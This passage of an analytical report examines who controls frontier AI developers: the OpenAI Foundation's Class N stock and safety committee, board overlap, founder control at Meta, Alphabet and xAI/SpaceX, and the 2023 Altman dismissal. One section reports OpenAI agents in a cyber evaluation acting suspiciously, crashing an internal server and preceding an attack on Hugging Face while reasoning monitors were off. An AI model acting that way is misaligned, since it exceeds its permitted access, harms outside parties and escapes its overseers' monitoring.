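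The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, not the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it review Altman's launch decisions. Under the memorandum, which OpenAI signed six months after publishing the framework, the committee can also require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release Altman has approved, even when the framework's thresholds would allow the release.

The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI hasn't published this contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether each major release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. They also can't tell whether the committee could halt a training run. The memorandum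 mentions halting releases, but the committee also oversees model development, and a dangerous training run is plainly a safety question.

In the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general made the company adopt these principles, but Not For Private Gain concluded that the promise doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

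### What happens if the Foundation's stake shrinks

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the other 47%. An article in Fortune (2026) described this as the nonprofit giving up "74% control". That is a mistake, because a share of the equity doesn't carry an equal share of the votes for directors. Microsoft, for example, has a slightly larger stake than the Foundation but appoints no directors.

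The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI falls whenever the company sells new shares to others. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% if OpenAI issued new shares for the whole amount. By the autumn OpenAI wanted at least another $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*. Raising $30 billion on those terms would reduce the stake to roughly 21.8%.

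The Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors even if it owned only 5% of the company, or no ordinary shares at all, as long as it held the Class N stock. But a smaller stake would make it easier for other stockholders to remove a director the Foundation wants to keep. The figures below assume that each ordinary share carries one vote and that removal takes two-thirds of all votes.

| Foundation's stake | Share of the other votes needed to remove a director |
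|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 22.3% | 86% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 5% | 70% |

Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would currently require almost every other large stockholder to agree. Microsoft could block the removal by siding with the Foundation, since together they probably still hold more than a third of the votes.

The stake also gives the Foundation a reason to want the company to grow quickly. At a company valuation of $1.4 trillion, the stake would be worth about $300 billion, so a pause that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the charity about $3 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC toward releasing models sooner. The warrant probably has little influence on any one decision, because a delay of a few weeks hardly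 matters over 15 years. The stake matters more, since directors can tell themselves that a higher share price means more money for curing diseases.

### Nine people on both boards

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors. All of them also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the SSC. In July, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards. In September, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined only the Foundation's board. The Foundation then had eleven directors, and nine of them made up the company's entire board.

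If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need votes from four of the other nine members to overrule the company, and those four would be voting against the company's board, on which they also sit.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and the argument has some merit. Directors who attend the company's meetings know its accounts, products and staff. A Foundation board of outsiders might dismiss a chief executive without realizing how the staff would react. But the nine directors who sit on both boards have different duties on each. As Foundation directors they must serve the mission and the public, while as company directors they must weigh stockholders' interests on everything except safety and security.

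Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N stock will chiefly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk. The same shares could be used to give the nonprofit control or to protect the directors, so their existence is little evidence of which use the directors have in mind.

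The attorneys general required some separation between the two boards. Delaware requires that, within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation have at least two directors who don't serve on the company's board, including the chair of the SSC. Christiano's appointment meets this condition. California requires at least one "current" Foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. Bonta would have little reason to insist on that reading, because a new outsider is more independent than a director who has just left the company's board.

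Most of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning they can't be employees or have a relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies, and Altman is the only employee on it. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with business ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten the Foundation had before Christiano joined. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Nubank and BNY are also customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers, and Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. A long halt to OpenAI's models could directly hurt Taylor's and D'Angelo's companies, and both men would have a vote on it, though none of this proves that a director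 would put business first.

The Foundation has also relied on the company for staff. A deputy general counsel of one of the company's subsidiaries signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and in September it still had no chief executive. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to use the company's employees, research and models free of charge when it reasonably needs them. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, its board decides.

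### What an observer without a vote can do

Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything regularly sent to the directors, and anything else they get about safety and security. He can't vote there, so he can't stop the board from approving a budget or keeping a chief executive. Attending gives him early information. If he hears in a company meeting that a launch will go ahead despite a failed test, he can take the matter to the SSC, which can halt the launch and on which he has a vote.

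Christiano is also an observer on the company's board and a voting member of the SSC. He still works as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal appears to apply to his government work, so it shouldn't limit him on the committee. But the government loses his help in testing models, including those of other developers.

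In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that people should judge developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. The committee he joined doesn't yet meet that standard, since most of its work is private.

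### Whether the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the SSC does more than advise is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. According to Kolter, nobody at the company resisted.

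His account suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release and that the company listens to it. But he doesn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. His description would fit a three-day delay over a missing document as well as a two-month delay over a dangerous ability. Because nobody resisted, the testimony isn't evidence of what would happen if Altman refused.

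It is even less clear whether the SSC asked for any of the later pauses, in the summer of 2026, or only heard about them. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. In September InfoCom, relaying TechCrunch, reported that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. Kolter hadn't then commented publicly on the security incidents, and OpenAI hadn't answered TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

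In September 2026, Not For Private Gain alleged that the Foundation might not be supervising the company as the attorneys general intended. Much of its case concerns the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack followed. OpenAI later acknowledged that its systems for monitoring its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

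These facts are good evidence that staff made poor decisions, but weaker evidence that the directors broke the mission-only rule, because nothing public shows that the directors knew about the suspicious activity or let profit influence their decisions. The coalition doesn't know whether anyone told the SSC. Its more convincing complaint is that the committee is made up of part-time directors with no known staff of their own. If the committee hears of a problem only after an attack, it can't use its formal powers to prevent that attack.

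The coalition also objected to the state of OpenAI's safety rules. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and European rules. It omits the Preparedness Framework's requirement to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and it mostly covers models released to the public. The Preparedness Framework still applies as company policy, but the coalition doubts OpenAI's commitment to the parts missing from the new framework. As of September, OpenAI also hadn't updated the Preparedness Framework to mention the SSC's power to halt a release.

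Even so, the coalition found no clear breach of the commitments themselves. Of the twenty it reviewed, it rated five as met, eight as presumably met, and four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. It called the other three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the company's support for the Foundation, and the independence of the company's board. These findings are reassuring because the coalition had opposed the restructuring from the start, but it had to judge many of the commitments without seeing the relevant documents.

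OpenAI has acted on some of these complaints. It had already promised in August to update the Preparedness Framework, and by 9 September the Foundation had appointed Christiano, who was not yet in the coalition's count of directors. Taylor said Christiano would strengthen the board's oversight. In its announcement, the Foundation did not mention new staff for the committee or explain what the committee had known before the July attack. Taylor's view of the Foundation's role may be part of the problem. He testified in May that the company "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

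The attorneys general had warned OpenAI when they approved the restructuring. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". They may have taken up the coalition's complaints since then in their regular meetings with OpenAI, which are private. Under the memorandum, disputes with California go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

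### Dismissing Altman, selling OpenAI and stopping a model

Dismissing Altman has become harder since 2023, when a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's directors who aren't employees. The article relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, so it is a second-hand account of one side's evidence. In September 2026 the board had eight such directors, so six would have to vote to dismiss Altman and three could block it.

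The Foundation can get around this rule. Suppose five of the eight nonemployee directors want to dismiss him and three refuse. The five also sit on the Foundation's board, where support from Kolter and Christiano would give them seven of eleven votes. They could then use the Class N stock to remove one of the three who refused, leaving seven nonemployee directors on the company's board. The five would be more than two-thirds of those seven. The two-thirds rule would therefore slow down a determined majority of the Foundation's board but not stop it. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable route, because they can freely replace only three of that company's seven directors.

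A sale of OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval as well as the usual board and stockholder votes, so the Foundation can veto a sale but can't force one. Its veto covers any sale of material assets, while stockholders usually vote only on a sale of "substantially all" of a company's assets. Selling the weights of one important model outright might therefore require the Foundation's approval, even if OpenAI kept the rest of its business.

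Altman, the company's board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can each stop a release. Only the SSC can do so from outside the company and against the wishes of the other two. Its weakness is that the Foundation's board created it and can presumably change its membership or powers. Nine of the eleven people who would vote on such a change also run the company. But the Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general before materially changing the SSC's authority, so the directors couldn't secretly weaken it before a disputed launch.

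Altman and his staff normally decide whether to retrain a model, and the company's board can overrule them. The SSC can also bring about retraining by blocking a release until the company has trained a dangerous ability out of the model. If the complaint is only that a model flatters its users or is politically biased, the committee would have to treat that as a safety issue before it could act. Otherwise, the Foundation's only option would be to appoint directors who wanted the change.

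### What a stock market listing would change

On the day OpenAI completed its restructuring, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed a confidential draft with the US securities regulator, but that a listing might "be a while" (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In late September Altman postponed the listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions" (Marketplace, *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, 2026). He argued that going public during a major change in what models can do might push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. But OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, so for now it needs private investors, who can also apply pressure.

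OpenAI has not announced any change to the Foundation's powers for a listing. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract would survive a listing. Selling ordinary shares to the public would not change the Class N stock. If bankers wanted public investors to help elect directors, the Foundation would have to approve the new voting stock in writing. The Foundation would also have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a charter amendment that ended its sole right to appoint directors.

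If OpenAI listed its shares, it would probably count as a controlled company, since the Foundation chooses the whole board. Anthropic used that status to put one of its founders on the nominating committee. OpenAI couldn't put Altman on its own nominating committee under its present agreement with California, which allows only independent directors on the company's audit, pay and nominating committees.

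## Developers controlled by a founder or a parent company

At Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, one or two founders hold most of the votes in the company that owns the models. Those votes decide who sits on the board and whether to sell the company, so they indirectly determine what happens to a model. None of the three has a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit, which can check the chief executive by choosing directors.

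The founder of Fulmar, an invented company, would control it if it had no trust. With 51% of the vote, she would fill all five board seats instead of two. She could choose the directors who review her work and block any merger, while holding just 10% of the money.

A founder who controls a developer can pause a model quickly. Suppose she learns on Monday that a model due out on Friday can help criminals break into banks. She can cancel the launch that afternoon without convincing a trustee or a committee, and investors who lose money as a result can't vote her out. But she has the same protection if she ignores the warning. A safety lead who disagrees with her can't appeal to anyone more powerful, and directors who overrule her may lose their seats at the next election.

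Investors have grown used to these terms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of American stock market listings in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns help explain why investors keep buying, but they don't show that founder control causes good results, because founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on it. Share prices also don't measure how carefully a company releases its products.

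### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, has 61% of the company's votes and roughly 13% of its stock, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. He owns nearly all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Figures from 2026 also put his share of the votes at 61%. *Meta AGM Results* cites that year's proxy statement to stockholders as giving him about 3.42 billion votes, and the turnout that Meta (2026) reported for the May annual meeting implies a total of about 5.62 billion.

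Because some shareholders didn't vote, Zuckerberg held about two-thirds of the votes at the meeting. A proposal to end the two-class share structure failed with 26.5% of the vote. If Zuckerberg voted against it, at least three-quarters of the other votes were in favor. John Elkann, one of the twelve directors, received 82.7%. If Zuckerberg supported him, Elkann probably received less than half of the other votes.

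Proposals on AI received much less support. One on oversight of the data Meta uses for AI received 10.2%, and one on data protection and chatbots received 6.6%. Even without Zuckerberg's votes, they would have received only about 30% and 20%. His shares let him block other investors who want to change the voting structure, but in 2026 most of those investors weren't trying to control his AI policy.

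This protection can be expensive for the company. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting stockholders who raised such issues at its annual meetings. If investors had held more votes, they might have forced a change earlier. They might also have ignored the problem, since a 2026 proposal to link executives' pay to child safety received only 3.4% of the vote.

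Zuckerberg has publicly taken both sides on whether to hold models back. In an August 2026 essay, he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta announced plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that, in an interview about the essay, he called it "quite dangerous" that some laboratories train more advanced models and don't release them. Yet in September, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, he cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

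The delay is decent evidence that a founder whom other stockholders can't outvote will sometimes hold a model back. It is weaker evidence about who inside Meta wanted the delay, because a safety team may have argued for it and Zuckerberg may only have agreed. No trustee or outside stockholder had to approve the delay or could have made him continue it.

The plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 depends more on Mark Zuckerberg's judgment than a delay does, because a delay can end the next day but publication is permanent. Publishing the weights would spread use of the model widely, as he wants, but he controls Meta and would still decide whether to publish. He told the interviewer that Meta doesn't release everything openly, so he would make that choice again for each new model.

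### Alphabet and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control together. They have 52% of the votes and own at most about 11% of the company, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about replacing the board, other stockholders would decide the result, which can't happen at Meta. Both are also directors, and Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists them as nominees for two of the ten board seats and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, for a third.

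DeepMind began as an independent company in London, and Google bought it in 2014. Its founders then spent years trying to regain some independence. The Verge Today, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, reports that they wanted the legal structure of a nonprofit because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) describes another option, a partial spinout from its parent company.

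Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted a commercial return on its research, which The Verge Today treats as the background to the refusal. Because Google already owned the company, the managers had little to bargain with except their willingness to stay. A nonprofit structure would have required Alphabet to give up control of a business it had bought and was still funding.

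DeepMind got an ethics board rather than an independent board, and most of its members were Google executives. Such a board might catch a careless project, but it couldn't achieve the founders' aim of keeping one company from controlling decisions about very powerful AI. If DeepMind's researchers had wanted to stop a system that Google wanted to sell, Google employees would have held the majority on the ethics board.

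DeepMind became even less separate from Google in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, now runs it as a senior vice-president and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. They thought the loss of Hassabis as chief executive, with no successor in that post, meant Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. A Google spokesperson described the change as an expanded role for Hassabis, focused on science and long-term strategy.

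Both accounts may be accurate. Hassabis wrote that he was giving up daily operations so that he could "help influence what is to come", and he may be very influential. But someone who wants to delay a Gemini model now has to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai. When they announced the change, Kavukcuoglu said that DeepMind's mission of building AI responsibly was the same as before and that the unit must work with "absolute intention and velocity", and Pichai wrote that Google had to accelerate. They had a commercial reason to hurry, because Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind, according to Axios.

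Google's 2025 safety framework also requires an internal body, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve the release of its most dangerous models. Alphabet's board set up a Risk & Compliance Committee in October 2025, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026). The committee is part of the board's general oversight of risk, which covers far more than AI. Everyone on these bodies works for Alphabet or sits on a board that Page and Brin can replace.

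Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Axios reported that he told the New York Times that Discovery Loop might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. The company has the separate legal existence that DeepMind's founders had asked for, though Google will invest in it and supply its cloud computing.

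### How xAI dropped its public benefit

xAI is the clearest case of a frontier developer removing its mission provision. Elon Musk founded the company, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023 and set it up as a benefit corporation in Nevada. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. That is even vaguer than Anthropic's mission, and it doesn't mention AI.

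Nevada's reporting duty was stricter on paper than Delaware's. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its impact every year and to publish a report. But xAI never published the impact reports expected of it, according to experts cited in a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting.

In May 2024 xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that this happened while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its mission. The change was on file with Nevada's secretary of state, but hardly anyone noticed. On 5 May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among AI companies that had chosen to become public benefit corporations, and Musk's lawyer also described it as one in court filings against OpenAI that month.

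Outsiders learned of the change later in 2025, after Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the filings and CNBC reported on them. The group accused xAI of using benefit corporation status for publicity and then abandoning it. The evidence fits that accusation, though it doesn't prove what Musk intended in 2023. xAI never published its reports and then dropped the duty to write them, so it had the reputation of a benefit corporation for a year or more while giving up almost nothing in return.

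A company's directors and stockholders decide on a change like this, so customers, staff without stock and the people xAI's models might harm had no vote. xAI does not appear to have disclosed how its directors and stockholders voted. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, xAI had no agreement that required it to warn a state attorney general, and as a private company it had no public investors to inform.

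The loss may have changed little about how xAI treated its models. According to critics cited by Dailymotion, Nevada law already made it hard for stockholders to hold companies to account, so the duty was probably hard to enforce while it lasted. But outsiders lost a yearly occasion to ask what xAI had done for society and compare the answer with its products.

### xAI inside SpaceX

In March 2025 xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and in February 2026 Musk's much larger rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI. Musk controlled the buyer and the seller in both deals, which SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus dated 3 June, describes as transactions between "entities under common control".

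SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 each and expected trading to begin on 12 June, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk holds more than 90% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Under the terms in the June prospectus, he would have 82.4% of the votes after the listing and about 46% of the stock, based on the prospectus's share counts. A group of investment officials who objected to the terms used lower figures, 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity, according to Fortune (2026).

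Part of the difference may come from 1.3 billion Class B shares that Musk can vote but hasn't yet earned. He keeps 1 billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market values and on data centers in space. Together, the 1.3 billion shares carry about a fifth of the company's votes, and without them Musk would still have 78%.

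Class B stockholders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which makes five on a board of eight. Musk's overall majority lets him fill the other seats too. If he sold enough stock to lose that majority, he could still choose most directors for as long as he held most of the Class B shares. Even if he sold all his stock except the shares he hasn't yet earned, he would hold about 73% of the remaining Class B votes, because a Class B share normally converts to Class A when its holder sells it.

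Musk is even harder to dismiss. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so in practice nobody can dismiss him without his consent. Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this "not common", according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive. Meta's stockholders can't outvote Zuckerberg, but its board could dismiss him and force him to replace its members. SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk, even if they all agree that he has become dangerous.

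If SpaceX's directors voted against releasing a Grok model that Musk favored, he could remove the Class B directors without giving a reason and appoint others. Several executives also depend on Musk for their pay, which the prospectus says he has had primary responsibility for setting. An engineer could refuse to work on the model, but Musk could replace any independent director the engineer complained to.

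The special shares do not expire when Musk leaves or dies. They become ordinary shares if he sells them to an outsider, but they keep their ten votes each if he passes them to relatives or certain trusts. His heirs could therefore choose most of the directors of a frontier AI developer without having worked there. Anthropic's Founder LLC, by contrast, loses its special share some time after fewer than three founders remain.

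Stockholders would also struggle to sue. SpaceX is a Texas company, and its bylaws let stockholders sue on its behalf only if they own 3% of the shares. At the listing price, that is about $53 billion of stock, whereas $2 million of stock is enough to sue over Anthropic's public benefit. Plaintiffs with that much SpaceX stock would still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A merely reckless release would probably not meet that test.

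Getting a proposal to a stockholder vote is almost as difficult. Except when nominating directors, a stockholder must own $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, have held it for six months, and ask for support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Stockholders other than Musk together have less than 18% of the votes, so no one can meet the last condition without asking him.

The investment officials argued that such terms break the principle of one share, one vote, and that other stockholders would carry most of the financial risk without a say. Defenders of founder control would answer that SpaceX disclosed the terms and nobody had to buy. That is a reasonable answer to investors but a poor one to people who might be harmed by an unsafe model, because they never agreed to the terms and can't escape the risk by selling shares.

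### Five developers compared

In the table, Google DeepMind's entries follow the chain up to Alphabet, and xAI's follow it up to SpaceX.

| Developer | Who elects most directors | Who could dismiss the chief executive | Mission clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, though the founders have a say over the seat that completes its majority | The board, with four votes if all seven directors attend | Yes, balanced against stockholders' interests |
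| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors | Yes, and only the mission counts on safety and security |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, whose members he can replace | None |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, if they agree | Pichai can replace the unit's head; Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai | None in law; the unit states a mission |
| xAI | Musk | Only Musk, through his Class B shares | None since May 2024 |

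## Where investors, partners and staff can force a decision

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could outvote or replace them. They dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night, the company's staff, investors and business partner had forced the directors to agree to take him back, although none of these groups had a vote. Three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

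### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Altman, board chairman Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

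Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. The directors also approached Anthropic about a merger, as Reuters reported at the time, but Anthropic declined.

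On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

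### Why a valid vote did not hold

The directors controlled OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work there. Seven hundred people can't normally move to a new employer together, because few companies could hire them all and the new one would have no right to use the old one's technology. Microsoft, however, had the money and computers to take them on, and it held a licence to OpenAI's models. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. The directors could have kept the name and the weights but had almost nobody left to run the models.

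Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's valuation earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. Nobody can tell how many people signed the letter because of the sale, and many may have trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse.

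The directors made it harder for staff to support them by explaining so little. In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had withheld information and misled the board for years, until directors could not believe what he told them. She said that they had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that he had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She said the directors acted secretly because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

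Sutskever supported part of this in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. By then he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

Critics object mainly to how the directors dismissed Altman. The directors gave him no chance to answer, did not consult Microsoft, and had no permanent successor ready. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had expected their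 decision to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

This is useful evidence about the directors' mistakes, but Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary. The summary is also consistent with Toner's complaint, because a board that can't rely on its chief executive's account of safety procedures has a safety problem even if no particular model prompted the vote.

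The episode is a limited guide to what would happen if a board paused a model, because the directors removed a popular leader, with little explanation, just before a large payout. A board that delays a model for two months and publishes the test results asks much less of its staff, who keep their colleagues, their jobs and most of their stock's value. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 set off no known revolt on this scale, but Altman supported them. A board that ordered a long pause against his wishes might still face one.

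### Money that depended on a new structure

Investors can also put pressure on a board over time by attaching conditions to their money. In October 2024, investors led by Thrive Capital put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters reported that they received convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. They could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change its structure and lift the cap on their returns within two years.

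The Japanese investment group SoftBank set a stricter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion first and $30 billion later. If OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion.

| | New structure in time | Old structure kept |
|---|---|---|
| Investors of October 2024 | $6.6 billion stays | $6.6 billion may have to be repaid |
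| SoftBank's round | Up to $40 billion | As little as $20 billion |
| Total | $46.6 billion | $20 billion |

Keeping the old structure could therefore have cost OpenAI $26.6 billion, more than seven times its reported 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion. A director could still have voted to keep that structure, but would then have had to explain how OpenAI would pay for its computers.

The investors most wanted a larger claim on future profits. Under the old rules, according to Transformer, any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit. The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps and gave everyone ordinary shares. If OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hope, the nonprofit will have given up a great deal. Transformer cites Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, about twice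 what it received.

The nonprofit kept its power to appoint the directors, which it would have lost under the proposal of December 2024. SoftBank still completed its investment in December 2025. The financing conditions gave OpenAI a strong reason to remove the profit caps, but ending the nonprofit's control was evidently not essential to the investors. Two attorneys general were also pressing for the nonprofit to keep control, and they could have gone to court. A board in a similar position should check which changes its investors' contracts require before conceding anything more.

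### Musk's offer for the nonprofit's assets

On 10 February 2025, while OpenAI was still planning to end the nonprofit's control, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for all the nonprofit's assets. The group included his company xAI and several investment firms. If the offer had succeeded, a competitor would have controlled whether OpenAI's models were paused, retrained or replaced.

Altman publicly rejected Musk's bid within hours, but the formal decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, which unanimously rejected it on 14 February. Taylor said OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the offer an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition.

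The nonprofit had no stock, so Musk could not bypass the board by making an offer to stockholders. Its directors could also refuse a high price if they thought selling would damage the charity's purpose.

But after refusing $97.4 billion, the directors would have struggled to persuade an attorney general that the $30 billion stake reportedly planned in December 2024 was a fair price for giving up control. Musk's lawyers told a court that he would withdraw the offer if the board kept the charity's mission and stopped trying to sell its assets, which suggests that he wanted to block the restructuring at least as much as he wanted to buy them.

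The bid may have helped the nonprofit keep control and get a much larger stake, but OpenAI's valuation also rose steeply during 2025, and the attorneys general were already reviewing the plan.

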